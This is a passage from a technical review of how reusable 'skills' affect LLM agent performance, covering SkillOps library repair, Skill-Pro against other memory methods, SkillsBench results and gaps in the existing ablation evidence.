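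Skill-Pro's acceptance test lacks the comparison with the current skill and the statistical test. By COMPOSER's standard, a skill that adds 0.05 to a return with a standard deviation of 0.23 would need nearly 60 games before adoption. But COMPOSER's task was easier because its rules mostly removed choices, and the record of a full search shows what the planner would have skipped under them. A new text skill can make the agent do something it has never done, so no existing record contains the result.

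### SkillOps: repairing a library as it grows

Broken skills can also harm an agent. *SkillOps* (Song, Pu and Zhao, 2026) uses the term *skill technical debt* for defects that build up as people copy, patch and connect skills. If an agent works around a missing file during one task, the file will still be missing for the next, so SkillOps repairs the skill library between tasks.

It describes each skill by a precondition, an operation, an output of a stated type, a validator that checks the output, and a list of known failures. For the PDF skill, the validator might check that every required field has a value. There is no separate termination condition. The software then looks for five kinds of defect:

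| Measure | Defect | Usual repair |
|---|---|---|
| Utility | The skill rarely contributes to a success | Remove it if a duplicate exists |
| Redundancy | Several skills do the same thing | Merge them |
| Compatibility | One skill's output does not fit the next skill's input | Add a converter |
| Failure risk | The skill often fails | Restore missing scripts or documents |
| Validation gap | Nothing checks the output | Add a validator |

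A skill can also inherit risk from the skills that supply its input. If its own risk and the inherited risk are weighted equally, a skill with a risk of 0.1 that depends on one with a risk of 0.9 gets a combined risk of 0.5, which may be enough for the software to add a validator. Including inherited risk raised success by only about half a percentage point.

The repairs follow simple rules and need almost no model calls. A pass over 2,000 skills took less than a second and cost a fraction of a cent. The software merges skills that have identical instructions, and it repairs a skill by copying the missing part from such a duplicate. This suits the experiment because Song and colleagues created most of the defects by copying real skills and damaging the copies, so an intact original was usually available. A broken skill that exists only once has no original to copy from, and two people who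 write the same skill independently will rarely use identical words.

In the clearest test of the repairs, seven agents used the same library of 200 skills before and after maintenance. Their success rates rose by 0 to 2.9 percentage points. The agent that improved most, which searches by both keywords and embeddings, went from 38.2% to 41.1%, or about 16 more successes in 555 attempts. An agent that chose skills with a language model gained 0.5 points. The library contained only real, curated skills, so there may have been little to repair.

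SkillOps also includes its own planner, and the combination solved 79.5% of the household tasks, compared with 70.6% for the best alternative. Most of this lead does not come from maintenance, because the alternative planner also reached 79.5% when it received the same structured details of each task, such as which object to move. Without those details, SkillOps scored 77.3% and the alternative 70.8%. Unlike in the other ALFWorld results in earlier sections, no agent played the games. A plan counted as a success only if it exactly matched the recorded sequence of actions, so a different plan that would have worked counted as a failure.

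Removing the maintenance stage from the full system lowered success from 79.5% to 71.9%. Removing only the converters lowered it to 13.2%, even though adding converters is part of maintenance. The second test must have disabled something the planner needs, so these figures don't show how much each kind of repair contributes.

It is also unclear whether the defects did much harm. In one comparison, every agent received the task details, and the library grew from 200 skills to 2,000, half of them damaged copies. The alternative planner improved from 70.6% to 80.4% without any maintenance.

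## What the measurements show

Skill-Pro's agent did better in Mastermind with learned skills than without them. Other kinds of memory can also help an agent, so a fair test has to compare skills with other kinds of memory on the same games and with the same model.

### Skill-Pro against other kinds of memory

Mi and colleagues compared Skill-Pro with an agent that had no memory and with seven other methods. Two of these, chain-of-thought and ReAct, only make the model reason before it acts. The other five store past experience as whole attempts, lessons (ExpeL), notes (A-MEM), workflows (AWM), or a mixture of lessons and partial attempts (G-Memory). Within each test, every method used the same frozen model, and each result is averaged over 50 episodes. The model was Qwen3-32B for the household games of ALFWorld and Gemma 2 9B for Mastermind. The researchers then gave the Mastermind skills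 to three other models.

The ALFWorld rows show success rates, and the Mastermind rows show average returns:

| Test | No memory | Best other method | Skill-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, training tasks | 0.312 | 0.700 (AWM) | 0.900 |
| ALFWorld, new tasks | 0.262 | 0.900 (AWM) | 0.909 |
| Mastermind, standard | 0.388 | 0.577 (G-Memory) | 0.606 |
| Mastermind, hard | 0.336 | 0.406 (G-Memory) | 0.463 |
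| Mastermind, hardest | 0.272 | 0.356 (G-Memory) | 0.333 |
| Mastermind, skills lent to Gemma 3 4B | 0.414 | 0.429 (ExpeL) | 0.444 |
| Mastermind, skills lent to Qwen3-32B | 0.497 | 0.592 (AWM) | 0.615 |
| Mastermind, skills lent to Llama 3.3 70B | 0.613 | 0.620 (whole attempts) | 0.647 |

Skill-Pro has a clear lead over the best rival only in the first row, where it won 45 of 50 games against 35, a difference of about 2.6 standard errors. The two methods tied on new household tasks. Most of the methods with memory did better on these than on the training tasks, so the new tasks were probably easier and left little room for a lead. In Mastermind, no difference between Skill-Pro and the best rival reaches two standard errors, including in the comparison Skill-Pro lost.

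The paper labels all the published spreads standard deviations, but they do not seem to measure the same thing. AWM's spread of 0.042 on the new household tasks matches the standard error for 50 games at a success rate of 0.900. Skill-Pro's spread of 0.287 matches the standard deviation of individual game results, each counted as a win or a loss, at a success rate of 0.909. A reader who compared the two spreads would wrongly conclude that Skill-Pro was much less consistent. Skill-Pro's success rate also cannot come from exactly 50 games, since 45 wins give 0.90 and 46 give 0.92.

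Comparing Skill-Pro with the best of seven rivals in each row is a demanding standard, though. AWM was the strongest rival in the household games but scored only 0.299 in hard Mastermind, less than the agent with no memory. Skill-Pro was first or close to first everywhere. When other models used its skills, Qwen3-32B scored clearly higher than it did without memory, while the gains for Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.3 70B were small enough to be due to chance.

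Mi and colleagues also tested Skill-Pro on function calls, using the fourth version of BFCL. Its accuracy was 0.433, compared with 0.383 for ReAct, 0.367 for chain-of-thought and 0.233 for the plain agent. The test included none of the five memory methods, so it shows that skills can add something to reasoning but not that they beat other ways of storing experience. The lead over ReAct is no larger than the standard deviation of Skill-Pro's score, 0.050.

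### What the reuse rate measures

The paper emphasizes reuse at least as much as scores. Its *reuse rate* is the share of stored units that the agent uses at least once during evaluation. In standard Mastermind, Skill-Pro had the highest reuse rate, at 92.5%, and the memory of whole attempts had the second highest, at 34.9%.

The two memories differ greatly in size. Skill-Pro's eight skills took up only 816 tokens. The other memory held 116,527 tokens at about 2,675 per attempt, or about 44 attempts. Suppose an agent picks a unit at random 20 times. The share of the memory it can expect to have used is:

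- 1 − (7/8)²⁰ = 93% with 8 units
- 1 − (43/44)²⁰ = 37% with 44 units

These shares are close to the published ones, although neither agent chose at random. A small library can therefore have a high reuse rate without a good selector or good skills. Adding a useful skill for a rare emergency would lower the rate. The rate also counts every use, whether or not the skill helped. Gemma 3 4B used 85% of the borrowed skills, but its return rose only from 0.414 to 0.444.

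The storage figures are more convincing. The five rival memories held between 40,510 and 391,706 tokens and added 434 to 5,210 tokens to the prompt per step. Skill-Pro used eight short texts and added 273 tokens per step, which is a real advantage even where it only matches their scores.

Mi and colleagues also report a *retrieval ratio* of 0.591, the share of steps on which the agent retrieves or activates a stored unit. If this counts only new selections, the earlier estimate of about 1.7 steps per skill holds. If it counts every step with an active skill, the agent had no skill on 41% of its steps, and the ratio doesn't show how long a skill lasts. They say multi-step skills reduce retrieval. The ratio is lower than for the three memories that retrieve on every step, but higher than for AWM (0.049, or about one retrieval every 20 steps) and G-Memory (0.097, or about one every 10).

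### SkillsBench

Skill-Pro's evidence comes mostly from games, and its skills are a few sentences long. *SkillsBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests the SKILL.md folders that people install in working agents, using tasks from fields such as finance, natural science and software engineering. Each task runs in its own container, and a test script checks whether the agent has passed. A skill may explain how to approach a class of tasks but must not contain the answer to the test task.

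The first version, from February 2026, compared agents with no skills, with *curated* skills that the benchmark supplied, and with *self-generated* skills that the agent wrote before starting. It covered 84 tasks, seven combinations of agent program and model, and 7,308 attempts. Curated skills raised the average pass rate by 16.2 percentage points, from 24.3% to 40.6% (the published figures are rounded). Self-generated skills lowered it by 1.3 points across the five combinations tested with them.

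A later version has 87 tasks, 18 combinations and 9,396 attempts. Curated skills raised the average from 33.9% to 50.5%, a gain of 16.6 points, and every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 points. The average gain hardly changed with newer models. Individual scores are harder to compare across versions because the task set has changed several times. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) notes that only 79 of its 87 tasks appear in an earlier snapshot of 86, and that some of the shared tasks have new instructions, skills or environments.

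Some of the gains come from a single piece of specialist knowledge. In one task, the agent has to find flood risks in data from river gauges. Without a skill, agents tried improvised thresholds or the wrong statistical distribution, and 1.9% of attempts passed. The curated skill names the distribution that the US Geological Survey uses and the function calls that fit it. With this skill, 68.5% of attempts passed.

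Curated skills made the results worse on 13 of the 87 tasks, by at most 7.4 points. In the first version this happened on 16 tasks, and Jiang and colleagues reported a largest loss of 39.3 points. Li and colleagues read the records of such attempts and found skills that replaced a good simple method with a heavy one, or sent the agent to a solver it could not debug. These skills described one correct procedure but did not specify when it was not worth using.

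The average gain is probably higher than a user would get from a skill picked off a public registry, for several reasons:

- Reviewers accepted a task only if skills made it much easier, so the benchmark leaves out jobs that agents do equally well without them.
- The benchmark's skills averaged 10.1 out of 12 on Li and colleagues' quality scale, compared with 6.2 for public skills.
- The right skills were already installed. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* repeated 84 of the tasks and found that performance dropped substantially when agents had to decide for themselves whether to load the skills, and again when it added distracting ones.

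*SkillBuffBench* (2026) makes the same criticism of hand-picked skills. It describes an ongoing comparison in which agents choose from an installed library, but reports no results yet.

Li and colleagues also acknowledge that skills lengthen the prompt, and that they did not compare them with irrelevant text of the same length. Their data provide some evidence against the extra text explaining the gains. Tasks with short skills gained 19.0 points and tasks with standard-length skills gained 21.5, while the five tasks with the longest skills gained 0.7. But these are different tasks, so skill length may not be the cause of the difference.

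### When models write their own skills

The updated SkillsBench tests self-generated skills more strictly. One session of the agent writes the skills without solving the task, and a fresh session then attempts the task with them. The results are worse than in the first version:

| Agent program and model | No skills | Self-generated | Curated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
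| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

Poor advice explains only part of this. Li and colleagues examined 12 attempts with Codex and Gemini CLI and found that in 10 of them the agent never looked at the generated skills. In Claude Code, both sessions shared one attempt, and in one case writing the skills used up the attempt before the second session produced anything.

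Other failures did come from the text. For a task about the mass of a scanned object, a generated skill warned that the coordinates were in millimetres and built in a conversion by a factor of 1,000. The agent followed it and submitted a mass that was wrong by three orders of magnitude. The curated skill had warned against exactly this assumption. (The researchers later changed the test to accept the millimetre reading too, so the example shows how firmly an agent follows a written assumption better than it shows a wrong answer.)

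*Knowledge or Calculator?* (2026) found a similar contrast in financial work, scoring 5,280 attempts per condition from 0 to 1. Curated skills raised the average score by 0.162, while self-generated skills raised it by 0.005, which is indistinguishable from zero. The curated skills helped most in building portfolios and managing risk, where they contained tested solvers, and much less in analysing companies. Part of their advantage therefore comes from working code that a person or a program has already checked.

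Agents in Skill-Pro, SELM and Skill1, by contrast, all benefited from skills that a model had written. The difference is that the model in those systems writes a skill after seeing attempts at the task and their results, whereas in SkillsBench it writes before anyone has attempted the task. Those systems also test each new skill or track how well it does.

In *Demystifying Agent Skills*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) had a model write skills from five past attempts, varying how many of the five had succeeded. They tested the skills on matched tasks from three benchmarks with GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) had six models each rewrite expert skills 30 times. The models were told to improve the skills but were given no task, attempt or score to learn from.

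| What the writer had | Change in success rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The task but no attempts (SkillsBench, updated) | −8.1 to −11.5 |
| Five failed attempts | −2.3 to −10.9 |
| Five successful attempts | +10.8 to +29.2 |
| An expert's skill, rewritten 30 times without feedback (SkillsBench tasks) | −10.3 to −23.0 |

The first three rows compare the skill with no skill, and the last compares it with the expert's original. A model can evidently write a useful skill if it has seen the job done properly. Seeing only failures was not enough in any of the six combinations of model and benchmark. In the tests with successful attempts, the skills came from matched tasks, so the results mainly measure repeated work and don't show that such skills would help with a new kind of job.

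In the rewriting experiment, Guo, Chen and colleagues also measured which parts of each expert skill were lost. They had the same model write ten skills on the topic without seeing the original, then split the original into single items, such as a list entry or a block of code, and checked which ones survived. After 30 rounds of rewriting, 84.2% of the items that appeared in all ten of the model's own versions remained, compared with 23.1% of those that appeared in none. Restoring the lost items that appeared in none of the ten recovered most of the drop in success on SkillsBench, about twice as much as restoring the other lost items.

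Guo, Chen and colleagues conclude that an expert's skill is valuable largely for what the model would not have written itself. Jiang, Huang and colleagues, by contrast, classified a sample of attempts and attributed 65.7% of the cases with skills to "procedural anchoring", in which the skill kept the agent on a reliable sequence of steps, and only 4.5% to missing facts. The two findings are compatible because they concern different skills. A skill that a model distils from its own successes can contain few facts beyond what the model already knew or discovered during the task, so it has to help mainly by making good behaviour more consistent. An expert's skill can also supply facts the model lacks, such as the name of the right distribution.

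Automatic methods may eventually produce better skills than people do. *Skill∞* (2026) starts from a generic skill and optimises it automatically. On SkillsBench tasks, the pass rate was 60.7% with its skills, 56.4% with human-curated skills, 45.5% with no skill and 42.9% with self-generated skills. Without the part of the method that improves its own optimiser, the pass rate was 55.9%, about the same as with human-curated skills.

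### Results with late-2026 models

The largest recent test comes from Zep, a company that sells memory software for agents. In *Learning by Doing*, Chalef, Evans and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 attempt tasks in customer service for a bank, writing programs that control simulated apps (AppWorld), and office operations under written policies. Their software wrote skills from the attempts that passed an outside check, in a format whose fields follow Skill-Pro's three conditions. Three cheaper models, GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, then attempted the same tasks with and without the skills.

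Skills raised scores by 4.5 to 18.8 percentage points in all 26 combinations of model, reasoning effort and benchmark. On the office tasks, each model did better with skills at its lowest reasoning effort than without them at its highest. Haiku 5.5, for example, passed 45.3% of attempts at low effort with skills and 35.8% at maximum effort without them.

Most of the gain came from tasks that Opus 5.5 had solved, so this is mainly evidence that one model's solution can help another repeat the job. In the bank tasks, the skills contained tool names as well as procedures. Some of these names have a numeric suffix that an agent can't guess and would otherwise have to find in the bank's documents. The agents with skills also had a longer prompt and an extra tool for reading them, and Chalef and colleagues did not separate these effects.

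Their smaller experiment tests skills on new ALFWorld games. Qwen3-8B learned from its own attempts at training games, and the software put the three best-matching skills in the prompt for each unseen game. The prompt also contained one solved game as an example. When this was always the same simple game, skills raised the success rate from 42.8% to 75.4%. When it matched the type of the current game, they raised it only from 74.6% to 82.8%. One well-chosen example could therefore provide much of the same benefit as these skills, but many comparisons leave out this simpler alternative.

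It is not clear whether stronger models gain less from skills. Zep's tests do not settle this, because they did not give the skills back to Opus 5.5. *SkillForgeBench* (2026), which has 842 tasks built from skills, finds that skill guidance mainly helps frontier models and does little to make up for weakness in others. In SkillsBench, the weakest model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, gained the least (4.1 points), but Claude Opus 4.8 gained only 8.4 while the weaker MiniMax M3 gained 23.3. Models of middling strength could gain the most, because weaker ones may fail to follow a skill and stronger ones may not need it.

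### The missing test of the three parts

All these experiments add or remove whole skills, or change how a system writes them. No study seems to have removed only a skill's activation condition or only its termination condition. Mi and colleagues' ablations remove all skills or parts of the learning loop, so they support using learned skills but not the claim that a skill should have three parts.

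Several studies come close on activation:

- *Not All Skills Help* (2026) hides skills that are unhelpful for a particular task. This was the largest single improvement in its system, a relative gain of 10.7%. One skill, which checks names against a contact list before requesting a payment, changed the average score by +0.50 on tasks about shared expenses and by −0.67 on tasks with a single app. Its overall average was −0.03, so a selector that looked only at the average would see a skill that does almost nothing.
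- *SkillFusion* (2026) combines several skills into one. Leaving out the step that standardises where each instruction applies lowered success from 79.9% to 76.8%.
- *Group of Skills* (2026) removed a field listing what to avoid. The search still found the required skills as often as before, but this does not show whether the agent used them any worse.

The first result shows that starting the right skill matters, but a program chose the skill, so the result is not evidence that a written condition would work as well.

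There is less evidence on when a skill should end. *SKILL.nb* (2026) found that success on web tasks fell from 38.4% to 32.6% without its execution gates, but the confidence intervals overlap, and a gate differs from a rule for ending a skill. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* recommends 17 practices for skill authors, one of which is to state when to stop or switch methods. *SkillShapley* (2026) estimates the value of each step in a skill and finds that the most valuable steps connect a condition to a specific action. The same method could in principle be applied to a stopping rule. *SkillAlchemy* (2026) removes stages from the process of creating a skill, such as the search for unstated requirements, but does not remove parts of the finished text.

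A direct test would compare four versions of each skill: complete, without the activation condition, without the termination condition, and without either. Researchers should replace any deleted text with neutral text of the same length. They should also run every version twice, once with the agent choosing its skills and once with the right skill already loaded. Otherwise, deleting an activation condition could lower the score just because the agent no longer chooses the skill.

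Skill-Pro's activation check already ends the turn-1 version of StrategicPlanning, so deleting that skill's termination condition should change nothing. This would not show that stopping rules are useless in general. Testing that requires skills whose activation condition stays true while they run, and an agent program that records when each skill ends.

Such an experiment would also need many more attempts than most of these studies made. An 80% chance of detecting a difference of 5 percentage points near a success rate of 50%, at the usual 5% significance level, requires about 1,570 independent attempts per version. With 50 attempts per version, the difference would have to be about 28 points to be as easy to detect. Running every version on the same tasks would reduce the number needed. SkillsBench's latest comparison included 9,396 attempts, so experiments of the necessary size are possible.
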